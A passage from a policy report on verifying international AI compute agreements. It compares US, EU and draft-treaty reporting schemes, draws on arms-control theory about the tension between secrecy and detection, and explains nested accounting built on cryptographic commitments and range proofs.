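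The useful precedent for a compute agreement is that one filing can serve both officials, who see each site, and the public, which sees a national total. As with chemical producers, the total protects confidentiality less in a country where one site accounts for most of it.

### The US reporting plan of 2023

The United States came close to having a register of large AI clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that acquired, developed or possessed one. The reports would cover each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not its tenants.

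Until the department set its own threshold, the order applied to machines in a single data center, joined by fast networks, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The order did not specify the bit length of the numbers in those operations. About 101,000 H100s or 25,000 Rubin chips would reach the threshold with 16-bit numbers, and about 5,700 Rubin chips would reach it with 8-bit numbers. A company could have kept two clusters just below the limit in two buildings and reported neither. The 2026 rule addresses this with the phrase "linked data centers".

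In September 2024, BIS proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports that would also cover activities planned for the following six months. Those plans would have been more valuable to competitors than a list of installed hardware. The executive order behind the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which restricts the publication of confidential business information collected under it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

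### The register in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require far more detail about hardware than any of these rules. Each state would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, giving its location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers and the interconnects between them. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of transfers.

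The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise between security and intrusion. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit on training, so an unregistered one would pose little danger by itself. It would also have cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, more than most hobbyists can spend. A lower threshold would cover more small laboratories and private owners, while a higher one would leave larger clusters unregistered.

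Several small clusters could still add up to a dangerous one. If an operator could join nine sets of 15 H100s without losing any speed, the 135 chips would reach the training limit in about 87 days, less than the time between two updates of the register. In practice, training over ordinary internet links would be slower. The operator would have to register the combined cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

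As chips get faster, the threshold also covers clusters with fewer chips. Two Rubin chips exceed 16 H100-equivalents when measured by TPP, and four do when measured by 16-bit speed. Nvidia sells these chips in servers of at least eight, so practically every new server would have to be registered. The threshold was chosen partly to exempt small users, but it will exempt fewer of them each year unless states raise it. Raising it would let faster clusters go unregistered, and these could reach the unchanged training limit sooner.

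Scher and colleagues also consider a staged approach, in which states begin with the largest clusters and add smaller ones later. This would be easier to start because the largest sites are few and hard to hide, but it would leave smaller clusters unregistered at first. If the first stage covered only clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, for example, a cluster just below that size could reach the training limit in about 12 days. The early stages would therefore be more useful for locating most chips than for enforcing the limit.

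The number of entries should not be an obstacle, since even a register listing each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would have fewer entries than Germany's register of motor vehicles. Verifying the entries would be much more work than storing them. The register would go to a joint technical body, and its serial numbers would expose manufacturers' output and failure rates to more officials than any current US filing does.

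### Chips or data centers

In their work on verification mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than data centers. An agreement on AI training limits computation, which chips perform, while a building's importance depends on what is installed in it. Any list of data centers also needs a minimum size. If the minimum were 1,000 H100-equivalents, a company could put 900 in each of 20 buildings and keep all 18,000 off the list. A list of chips would include them whatever the size of the building.

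Tracking chips also makes it possible to notice that something is missing without knowing where to look:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips confirmed destroyed

Suppose the manufacturer of a new chip reports making 1,000,000 of them in a year. States register 975,000, and inspectors confirm that another 20,000 have been destroyed. Somebody has to account for the remaining 5,000, which would fill 69 racks. A list of data centers does not allow this calculation, because nobody knows how many data centers there should be.

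The calculation needs a reliable starting point, which exists for future chips but not for those already sold. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million existing chips to an owner. Manufacturers' sales records would reduce that number, but resellers may have kept poor records or prefer not to share them.

An operator could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If 1.5% of the chips on the 144,000-chip campus needed replacing each quarter, the operator would report 2,160 as broken. If one in 30 of those still worked, the operator could keep 72 undeclared working chips every quarter, enough for a rack. To prevent this, companies would have to store broken chips until an inspector had seen them destroyed.

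Serial numbers don't prove identity, because someone can copy a printed number onto another part, and reading the number electronically means trusting the server that reports it. Tracking features built into the chips could be harder to fake, but manufacturers such as Nvidia oppose them. A large data center is easier to verify, since its power supply and cooling equipment are visible from outside and its owner can't easily move it.

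A more basic objection comes from the history of US export control, where officials could know exactly which country a chip was in and still not know that a company in another country was using it. The November rule was a response to this problem. Even a perfect register of chips would not solve it unless the register also recorded users.

Scher and Thiergart would supplement a chip count with compute accounting to check what the chips do. With that addition, their case for counting chips to track the total stock is persuasive. Inspectors would still need a list of sites to know where to go. The draft treaty combines chip and site records by registering each cluster's location and the serial numbers of its chips.

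### The schemes compared

The table summarizes what each scheme requires. The fields in the November rule cover what an operator needs for its own compliance, and the government sees this information only in some cases.

| Scheme | Accounting unit | Main fields | Frequency | Reader | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on exports to China, January 2026 | Product and shipment | Chip specifications, US shipments, remote end users, security measures | Before export | BIS and other US agencies | Applications withheld from the public, with a national-interest exception |
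| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Data center or linked data centers | Customers' headquarters and parents, capacity supplied, exempt uses | At export or transfer, and when the use changes | The operator, and BIS in a license application or investigation | As for the January rule |
| EU energy reports | Data center with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Location, owner, installed power, energy and water use, server capacity | Every year | National governments and the Commission | Site figures confidential, national and EU totals public |
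| US executive order of 2023, revoked | Large cluster in one data center | Existence, location, total computing power | Every quarter, in the 2024 proposal | BIS | Publication restricted by the Defense Production Act |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Location, chip types and quantities, serial numbers, interconnects | Every 90 days, and 14 days before a transfer | Joint technical body | Information on training runs shared with the United States and China |

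The schemes look more alike when applied to the operator that moved 50 of its 2,000 racks from a chatbot service to a secret training project. The location and total computing power reported under the 2023 order would have stayed the same. The EU report might show slightly higher energy use, but even if the moved racks used 50% more power, the campus's consumption would rise by only about 1.25%, which a hot summer or a busier chatbot could also explain.

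The January rule would apply only if the chips had gone to China under one of its licenses, and even then the names of the users might not change. Under the November rule, the operator would be breaking the law if the secret project belonged to a restricted customer, because fifty Rubin racks have a TPP of 504 million, 42 times the threshold. But no routine report would reveal the violation.

In the draft treaty's register, all 3,600 serial numbers would still be correct. The interconnect field might reveal the diversion, because racks that serve a chatbot can work separately, while a large training run needs fast connections between them. An inspector could see that the entry was out of date if the operator had to lay new cables, but the entry would still be correct if the racks were already on one fast network.

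## How would governments and companies weigh secrecy against detection?

A state has reason to accept a more detailed declaration if what it learns about its rivals is worth more than what it reveals to them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model the same choice for weapons between two states and explain why some agreements fail even though both sides would gain from them.

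### A model of inspection

In the model, state B can build up its arms in secret, and state A wants to prevent this. A offers B a settlement of their disputes. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and then whether to arm anyway. If A expects or detects arming, it can respond with sanctions, war or a build-up of its own, any of which would leave both states worse off. An agreement avoids those losses, and A can use part of what it saves to reward B for complying.

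B complies if the reward it risks losing outweighs the gain from cheating. In slightly simplified notation, this means that

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the two states save by keeping the agreement, G is what B would gain by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. δ is a little below 1 because both states care less about the future than the present.

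Suppose S is 2, G is 6, k is 0.05 and δ is 0.9. A needs to detect at least 19% of unfinished attempts if an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 82% if the chance is 30%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it rises as cheating gets faster. It would probably be high for an agreement on compute, because a single Rubin rack could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 18 days.

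Monitoring also shows A other things, such as where B's defenses are weak. If B is open enough, A would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. B's security therefore limits how much monitoring it can accept, and an agreement is possible only if that limit is at least as high as the minimum A needs. If A needs to detect 47% of attempts, but any monitoring that detects more than 40% would expose B too much, the two states can't agree.

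Coe and Vaynman find that without this side effect, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could reveal enough to satisfy A. This suggests that negotiators on compute should look for checks that reveal little beyond whether a party is complying. However, Coe and Vaynman assume that A never gets a false alarm. Frequent false alarms would make any agreement harder to keep, because A would sometimes punish B when B had not cheated.

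A state may also refuse monitoring when it has no violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. If a state or company refused to list its racks, a verifier could easily mistake the refusal for a sign of diversion.

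### How the INF Treaty got its inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how changing the inspection method can make an agreement possible. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. These missiles were small and traveled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably count them and the two countries needed inspections.

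In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused because inspectors would have learned about weapons that the treaty didn't cover. US officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth and radar technology.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic waste and incompetence than with protecting its strength. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations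 but judged that they would detect enough.

A compute verifier might use a similar sensor that shows only whether the racks in a hall exchange enough data to train a large model together. It would not have to identify the tenant, but it would need to run all the time, because a rack can switch to different work within minutes, whereas a missile's type doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

### Dual use

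In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They compare 24 weapon technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspector might learn.

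Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states accepted intrusive inspections. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. Warships are widely used but easy to tell from civilian ships, and states limited them in the 1920s and 1930s without any inspections. Agreements almost always fail for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons were one example, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the United States considered inspections too revealing.

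Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because the difference between military and civilian systems lies in their code, which states will not want to show. This forecast is about AI systems, so it is weaker evidence about chips. They left microprocessors out of their data because microprocessors are only components of weapons.

The theory suggests that the answer differs from field to field in a compute declaration. A verifier can count chips without knowing whether their work is civilian or military, and the largest sites are hard to hide. Chip counts therefore resemble the warships, for which states accepted limits with little or no inspection. Workload fields are the ones that would expose reallocation in place, but they are in the dead zone because the verifier would have to examine the work itself.

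Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with technologies in the dead zone instead of limiting which ones they possess. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be a serious weakness in a limit on training, since a finished run is hard to undo.

### Inspecting bodies that keep secrets

Coe and Vaynman mention a neutral inspecting body as one way to ease the conflict between secrecy and detection, since it could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) examines how such bodies gain access to secrets. States and companies often have information that would prove a violation or clear them of one, but they usually stay silent because competitors and enemies could use it against them if they published it.

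An international body can encourage the disclosure of sensitive information with what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system. The body restricts who may read the information, has its own experts check it, and publishes only their conclusions. Almost half of international organizations have a process of this kind. These systems don't have to be leak-proof, because an organization that only reduces the risk of leaks will still receive more information than one that publishes everything. An official at one organization told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states to hack into some of its systems. Members used them anyway because the systems still kept everyone else out.

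Carnegie and Carson also explain that companies can't always solve the problem by publishing totals, because totals may leave out the details that would settle a dispute and others have little reason to trust a summary from an interested party. When the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly supporting its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to provide details of the shipbuilders' costs, calling them commercially sensitive. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting its companies or hiding a violation. An operator that declared only a campus total would raise the same doubt.

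The best evidence on whether protecting secrets encourages disclosure comes from nuclear inspections. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson find that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But this intelligence was mostly about other countries, and states shared it in the hope of exposing rivals. A company that lists its own server racks mainly reveals information about itself, so it is only an inference that better protection would persuade companies to declare more.

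### A simple inequality for compute

Nobody has tested these theories on compute declarations, but their logic fits into a simple inequality. A finer accounting unit is worthwhile for a state if

Δd × D + R > q × E + c

Δd is the increase in the chance of detecting a rival's diversion. D is the harm the diversion would do, multiplied by the chance that the rival attempts it. R is any other benefit, such as access to chips. Among the drawbacks, E is the harm the additional details would do if they reached a rival, q is the chance that they reach one, and c is the cost of collecting and checking them.

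In the earlier example with 20 halls, measuring each hall separately instead of the campus as a whole raised the chance of detection from 26% to 48% when the halls shared an error of 3 percentage points, so Δd is 0.22. The other values in the table are invented, and c is 1 for every state. The last column gives the highest chance of a leak at which the finer unit is still worthwhile.

| State | Harm from rival's diversion (D) | Other benefits (R) | Harm from a leak (E) | Highest acceptable chance of a leak |
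|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 100 | 2 | 40 | 58% |
| Lagging state | 50 | 10 | 60 | 33% |
| Host of foreign-owned data centers | 10 | 30 | 20 | Any |

If the declarations went straight to the rival, q would be 1, and neither the leading nor the lagging state would accept hall figures. Both states would accept them if the declarations went to an inspecting body that leaked 20% of the time. An agreement needs both states, so the body would have to convince the more reluctant one. The inequality understates the benefit if better detection also discourages the rival from trying to divert compute.

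A state that leads in AI fears diversion because it could lose its lead, but it also has the most advanced training systems to keep secret. It would probably prefer to inspect others without being inspected, which would avoid most of the risk of exposing its own secrets. The location checks proposed in Congress, for example, would apply only to chips outside the United States.

A lagging state's most damaging secret may be how little compute it has. Coe and Vaynman write that Britain opposed arms inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard". A list of halls might also show which chips had been smuggled and which sites were worth attacking. After what happened in Iraq, a lagging state may well assume that its rival has spies in any inspecting body. If it put the chance of a leak at 50%, it would refuse. But if it feared that a secret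 American project could give the United States a permanent advantage, D might be 200, and it would accept a leak risk of up to 88%.

A host state such as Malaysia has few AI secrets. Its main risk is that foreign companies will take their data centers elsewhere if it reveals too much about them. It gains little from detecting diversion but a lot from continued access to American chips, so it would accept hall figures even if they were certain to leak. Without chip access as a benefit, it would accept at most a 6% risk of a leak. The host's position therefore depends mainly on what the chip-exporting country demands, and could change quickly if that country relaxed its rules.

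### Four kinds of companies

The same inequality applies to companies, but D is usually much smaller for them. If a rival state secretly trains a dangerous model, the whole country suffers, while the company that filed a detailed declaration bears most of the commercial cost. So companies will tend to prefer coarser units than their governments do. Beyond this, their interests differ, though the details below are partly inference.

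AI developers have the most to lose from filling in the network and workload fields, but they also gain the most from detecting competitors' violations. A developer that keeps to a training limit while another secretly exceeds it could lose its customers within months.

Cloud providers would worry about revealing their customers and prices. A provider that voluntarily declared its customers might lose them to one that didn't, so providers have some reason to prefer a rule that binds every provider. They also face legal risks that developers don't, and good records of customers and capacity would help them show they had complied with the November 2026 rule.

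Landlords lease buildings, power and cooling to companies that bring their own chips. They can declare a hall's power supply and the name on the lease, but may not know which chips are inside. Their main secrets are vacancies and rents. If a landlord announced a lease worth $480 million a year and then declared that the tenant had 200 MW, anyone could calculate a rent of $200 per kilowatt per month. But a landlord's electricity records would give a verifier a separate check on the tenant's chip count, and landlords could provide them without learning anything about the tenant's work.

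Serial numbers are sensitive for chip makers because they could reveal output and failure rates. Requiring data centers to keep the inventory would cost chip makers less than requiring new features in every chip. Chip makers also have to sell in countries that distrust the United States, where even a harmless tracking feature could put off buyers.

### What chip makers withheld in 2021

The US government encountered some of these interests in September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. The Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain to fill in a questionnaire by November 8. It asked chip makers to report their stocks and unfilled orders and to name the top three customers for each product, with each customer's share of sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools if companies didn't cooperate.

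Companies could mark parts of their answers confidential, but this did not satisfy all of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said its answer disclosed no data about specific customers. According to Korean news reports, Samsung and SK Hynix also left out customer details, and SK Hynix grouped its inventory by use, such as chips for computers. These companies were answering a foreign government, and their customers competed with each other.

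The department still received answers from more than 150 companies and other respondents, and in January 2022 it reported that chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Grouped figures were enough to measure the shortage, but they could not have shown whether a particular customer was hoarding chips. Detecting diversion also tends to require details about individual customers. If a compute agreement relied on voluntary answers, companies would probably report their stocks and totals but leave out their tenants.

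### The dispute over chip location

US lawmakers have since proposed a much more intrusive measure for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently said there was "no evidence" that the company's chips were being smuggled to China, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

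The proposed Chip Security Act does not settle how companies must verify a chip's location. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text lists periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as one of several options, and that the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a buyer could move chips out of sight before the auditors came.

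Another option is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal sent over the internet. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most about 1,000 km away. This would check each chip individually but record only its approximate location. It could show that a chip in Malaysia had not gone to Beijing, but would not reveal which hall it was in, who rented it or what it was doing. Location checks therefore expose far less than a list of racks and their tenants, but they cannot detect when a chip is reallocated without being moved.

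The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed even this, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. If Foster's account is right, the industry's public objection was partly about cost and sales, and governments should be wary of similar claims that rack-level declarations are impossible.

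Nvidia had reason to worry about sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia answered publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill of the same name cannot be read as requiring kill switches or anything else that hinders a chip's operation. That answers the fear that Washington could turn the chips off, but a Chinese buyer may still dislike a foreign company checking where they are.

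In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. China's government denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) describes his approval as the last one the three bills needed.

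The House text of the defense bill is dated December 8. The next day, RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported that the bill, which was not yet law, would tighten limits on chip exports to China. If the final version includes location checks on the terms the House committee approved in March, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose them.

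### When companies would want more detail

Companies may favor finer reporting if it keeps a market open. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, US officials must choose between broad export limits and widespread smuggling, and that checks would let American companies export more. If detailed reports cost a chip maker $30 million a year and a foreign market earns it $500 million, the reports are worth the expense if they raise its chance of keeping that market by more than 6 percentage points. The reporting exemption in the November 2026 rule is already a bargain of this kind.

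The argument is weaker when a company expects to keep its access, or to lose it, whatever it reports. Chip makers would want a firm promise of export licenses in return for more detail. If a government accepted the reports and then banned the exports, companies would be less willing to provide that detail the next time.

A company may also want proof that its competitors are complying. Carnegie and Carson note that companies will reveal their own costs and profits in a trade dispute if this helps show that a foreign government broke the rules. Similarly, a cloud provider that turned away restricted customers would gain if detailed declarations exposed a competitor that had accepted such customers. The provider would want the declarations to go to an official body, because publishing them would reveal its own customers too.

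Some companies would profit from reporting requirements. Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology came out in support of the Chip Security Act in June 2026. These companies know whether tracking works, but they also have a financial interest in it because they would sell it. Large cloud providers might support detailed declarations because the expense would weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. If a reporting system costs $5 million a year, that is trivial for a company with 100,000 racks but a heavy expense for one with 50.

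## How could one account be kept at several levels of detail?

An operator could keep a full record of its chips on site and send out only totals, while inspectors check random parts of the record to confirm the totals. Under this arrangement, called nested accounting, negotiators don't have to choose one accounting unit for all readers.

### The scheme step by step

Take the campus with 20 halls of 100 Rubin racks each, or 144,000 chips. A nested account could work like this:

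1. Every day, the operator records each chip's serial number and position, and each rack's chip count, tenant, network and type of work. The record stays on site. The operator sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the record without revealing it.
2. The operator adds up the figures. Rack figures sum to hall figures and hall figures to a campus figure, and the state adds its campuses together.
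3. Each reader receives an agreed level. The public might see the national total, a rival state the campus totals, and an international inspecting body the hall totals.
4. Inspectors pick racks at random after the commitment has arrived. The operator opens the records of those racks, and the inspectors compare them with the commitment, the totals and the hardware.
5. If something doesn't match and the operator can't explain it, inspectors may open the next level down for that part of the campus.

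Like a mailbox declaration in nuclear inspections, the daily commitment prevents the operator from rewriting its record after it learns where the inspectors are going.

Besides totalling its racks by building, the operator could total them by the country where each tenant's parent company has its headquarters. The November 2026 US rule depends on a total of this kind, so officials could receive that figure instead of a customer list and check it by opening a few racks at random.

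Filing a record of every rack with a central body would also allow random checks, but anyone who copied the register would have all 2,000 lines. Under the nested scheme, a thief would find only totals, codes and the records of racks that inspectors had already opened. If inspectors opened 59 racks each quarter, those records would cover about 11% of the racks after a year, and many would be months old. However, a central body could search all the records at once, for example for a serial number that appears on two campuses.

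The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) proposes something similar for nuclear warheads. It describes four levels of detail for declaring them: a national total, totals by type and status, totals by facility, and a list with each weapon's serial number and location. States could start with the total and add detail as trust grew. But totals are much easier to falsify than itemized lists, so the early declarations would inspire little confidence. By the time states agreed to exchange lists, they would have missed the chance to check years of earlier changes. The Council therefore suggested that states exchange complete lists in a protected form from the start and open only parts of them.

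### Commitments

A commitment is a code that someone computes from a piece of information and hands over before revealing the information. It has to be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the information from the code, and binding, meaning the sender can't later produce different information that fits the same code.

The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different hash.

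Hashing alone doesn't hide a small number. A Rubin rack holds between 0 and 72 chips, so if the operator sent a hash of the count, anyone could hash all 73 possible counts in a fraction of a second and find the match. Adding the rack's name and the date would hardly help, because a rival could guess those too. The operator therefore adds a long random number, the secret, before hashing. With a 256-bit secret, a rival would have to try about 10^77 possibilities for each count. The operator uses a new secret for each rack every day, because an unchanged hash would reveal that the count had not changed.

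The operator could instead encrypt each record with a separate key and send it, an option the National Research Council also considered. But the verifier would then hold a copy of the data and could read it if someone stole the keys. A hash doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the record. The operator has to keep the original safe, because it can't open a record it has lost.

### Four racks in two halls

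Consider a tiny campus with two racks in each of two halls. The operator computes a hash for each rack, then one for each hall from the counts and hashes of its racks, and finally one for the campus:

| Unit | Chips | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Rack A1 | 72 | a1 = hash(72, A1's details, secret) |
| Rack A2 | 68 | a2 = hash(68, A2's details, secret) |
| Rack B1 | 72 | b1 = hash(72, B1's details, secret) |
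| Rack B2 | 60 | b2 = hash(60, B2's details, secret) |
| Hall A | 140 | a = hash(72, 68, a1, a2) |
| Hall B | 132 | b = hash(72, 60, b1, b2) |
| Campus | 272 | c = hash(140, 132, a, b) |

This structure is a sum tree. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) describes how companies such as cryptocurrency exchanges can use one to prove how much they owe their customers. Here, the operator sends the verifier only the total, 272, and the hash c.

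Suppose the inspectors pick rack A2. The operator shows them A2's details and secret, the count and hash of rack A1, and the total and hash of hall B. The inspectors hash A2's record to get a2. They add 72 and 68 to get hall A's total of 140, and compute the hall's hash, a. Then they add 140 and 132 to get 272, and compute c. If the result matches the c they already hold, A2's record was part of the account. They can then go to the rack and check that it holds 68 chips. If the operator had changed the 68 to 72 after learning of their choice, a2, a and c would all have been different.

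Each hall's hash has to include the two rack counts separately. An early version of the sum tree included only their total, which would have let the operator declare 72 chips for hall A instead of 140. The operator would tell the inspector checking A1 that A1 had 72 chips and A2 had none, and tell the inspector checking A2 that A2 had 68 and A1 had four. Both pairs add up to 72, so both checks would pass, and the inspectors would discover the false total only if they compared the figures they were given.

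The corrected tree still exposes neighboring totals. To check A2, the inspectors had to learn that A1 holds 72 chips and hall B holds 132, neither of which they had asked about. If the operator joined 2,000 racks in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, the tree would have 11 levels. Opening any rack's figure would reveal one other rack's exact figure and up to ten larger subtotals. These disclosures matter little for chip counts, but a tree that added up each customer's capacity would leak commercial secrets at every inspection.

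### Adding figures without opening them

Commitments that can be added together while they are still closed avoid this leak. Cryptographers call them additively homomorphic. The kind that Chalkias and colleagues recommend, a Pedersen commitment, has the form

C = g^v × h^r

where v is the count and r is the secret. The public values g and h belong to a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy but working back to the exponents is extremely hard. For every possible count, some secret would give the same C, so C alone reveals nothing. To open C as a different count, the operator would have to work out which power of g equals h. The two sides must therefore choose g and h in a way that keeps the operator from knowing this.

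Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, and so adds the counts. Here are the four racks again, with short secrets for readability:

| Unit | Chips | Secret | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack A1 | 72 | 15 | g^72 × h^15 |
| Rack A2 | 68 | 41 | g^68 × h^41 |
| Rack B1 | 72 | 23 | g^72 × h^23 |
| Rack B2 | 60 | 9 | g^60 × h^9 |
| Hall A | 140 | 56 | g^140 × h^56 |
| Hall B | 132 | 32 | g^132 × h^32 |
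| Campus | 272 | 88 | g^272 × h^88 |

The verifier receives the four rack commitments, the campus total of 272 and the campus secret, 88. It multiplies the four commitments and checks that the result equals g^272 × h^88. To open rack A2, the operator discloses the rack's chip count, 68, and its secret, 41, and the inspectors check both numbers against A2's commitment. The inspectors learn nothing about how the other 204 chips are divided between A1 and hall B.

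Because the figures are hidden, the operator could cheat by adding a fake rack with −72 chips. The campus total would fall to 200, and the multiplication would still work. The operator therefore has to attach a range proof to each commitment, showing that the hidden count lies between two limits without revealing the count.

One kind of range proof uses binary digits. In binary, 68 is 1000100, or 64 + 4. The operator commits to each of the seven digits separately and proves that every digit m satisfies m × (m − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. It then proves that the digits, multiplied by 64, 32, 16 and so on, add up to the committed count. This shows that the count is between 0 and 127. A second proof of the same kind shows that 72 minus the count is not negative, so the count is at most 72.

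Range proofs also work on totals. An operator could commit to the TPP that each rack supplies to restricted customers, multiply the commitments to get a commitment to the sum, and prove that the sum is below the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million. Officials would learn that the operator was under the threshold, but not whether it was at 2 million or 11.9 million.

The number of commitments could itself reveal how many racks a campus has. The operator can hide the true number by adding dummy records with zero chips. The IETF, the internet standards body, recommends similar decoys in RFC 9901, its November 2025 standard for revealing single fields of a signed record.

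An operator with a powerful quantum computer could break the binding property of Pedersen commitments and open old declarations as different figures, although the declarations would stay secret. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) describes additive commitments and range proofs designed to resist quantum computers.

### An escrow for treaty declarations

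The United States has asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear sites, which would show where to strike if talks collapsed. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) propose that North Korea commit to the full list at the start and reveal it site by site as negotiations progress.

The scheme by Philippe and colleagues lays a grid over North Korea, with points about a mile apart. Each of the 151,200 points has its own place in a tree of hashes. The researchers expect only 100 to 200 points to contain a site, and North Korea would commit to the rest having none. The top of the tree is a single hash, short enough for a diplomat to carry on a piece of paper.

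The record for each North Korean site has an outer and an inner layer. The outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of the inner layer, which lists warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could open the outer layer when the two sides plan a visit, and the inner layer just before inspectors arrive. The outer layer also includes a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number. Each later declaration's signed commitment would include a hash of the previous one, so that North Korea could not rewrite the history.

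The grid would be useful for compute too. If satellite images showed unexplained cooling towers, the verifier could name the grid point and ask the state to open its commitment there. If the commitment showed a declared data center, inspectors could visit it in the normal way. If the state had committed to "nothing", the verifier would have grounds for a special inspection. The grid would keep the state from claiming afterward that it had declared the site all along, but the verifier would still need other evidence, such as satellite images, to find a hidden site.

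Who chooses the order of inspections affects how much they prove. Philippe and colleagues note that choosing sites at random would give the United States more confidence, but North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators to decide which missile silos a state must show to be empty, so that neither side controls the choice. The same method could be used to pick racks under a compute agreement.

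Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2005, the National Research Council gave SHA-1 as its example of a secure hash function. Researchers later produced two documents with the same SHA-1 hash, and a declarant who could do that might commit to one record and later reveal another. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the commitment stays binding as long as one of them is secure. Each side could then contribute a function it trusts.

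### Keeping the evidence inside the data center

Even a well-protected list of racks depends on the operator's word about what each rack is doing. Cankaya (2026) describes a design that could supply evidence of this. The design appears in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It assumes that the operator and the verifier belong to rival states and that neither trusts the other's chips.

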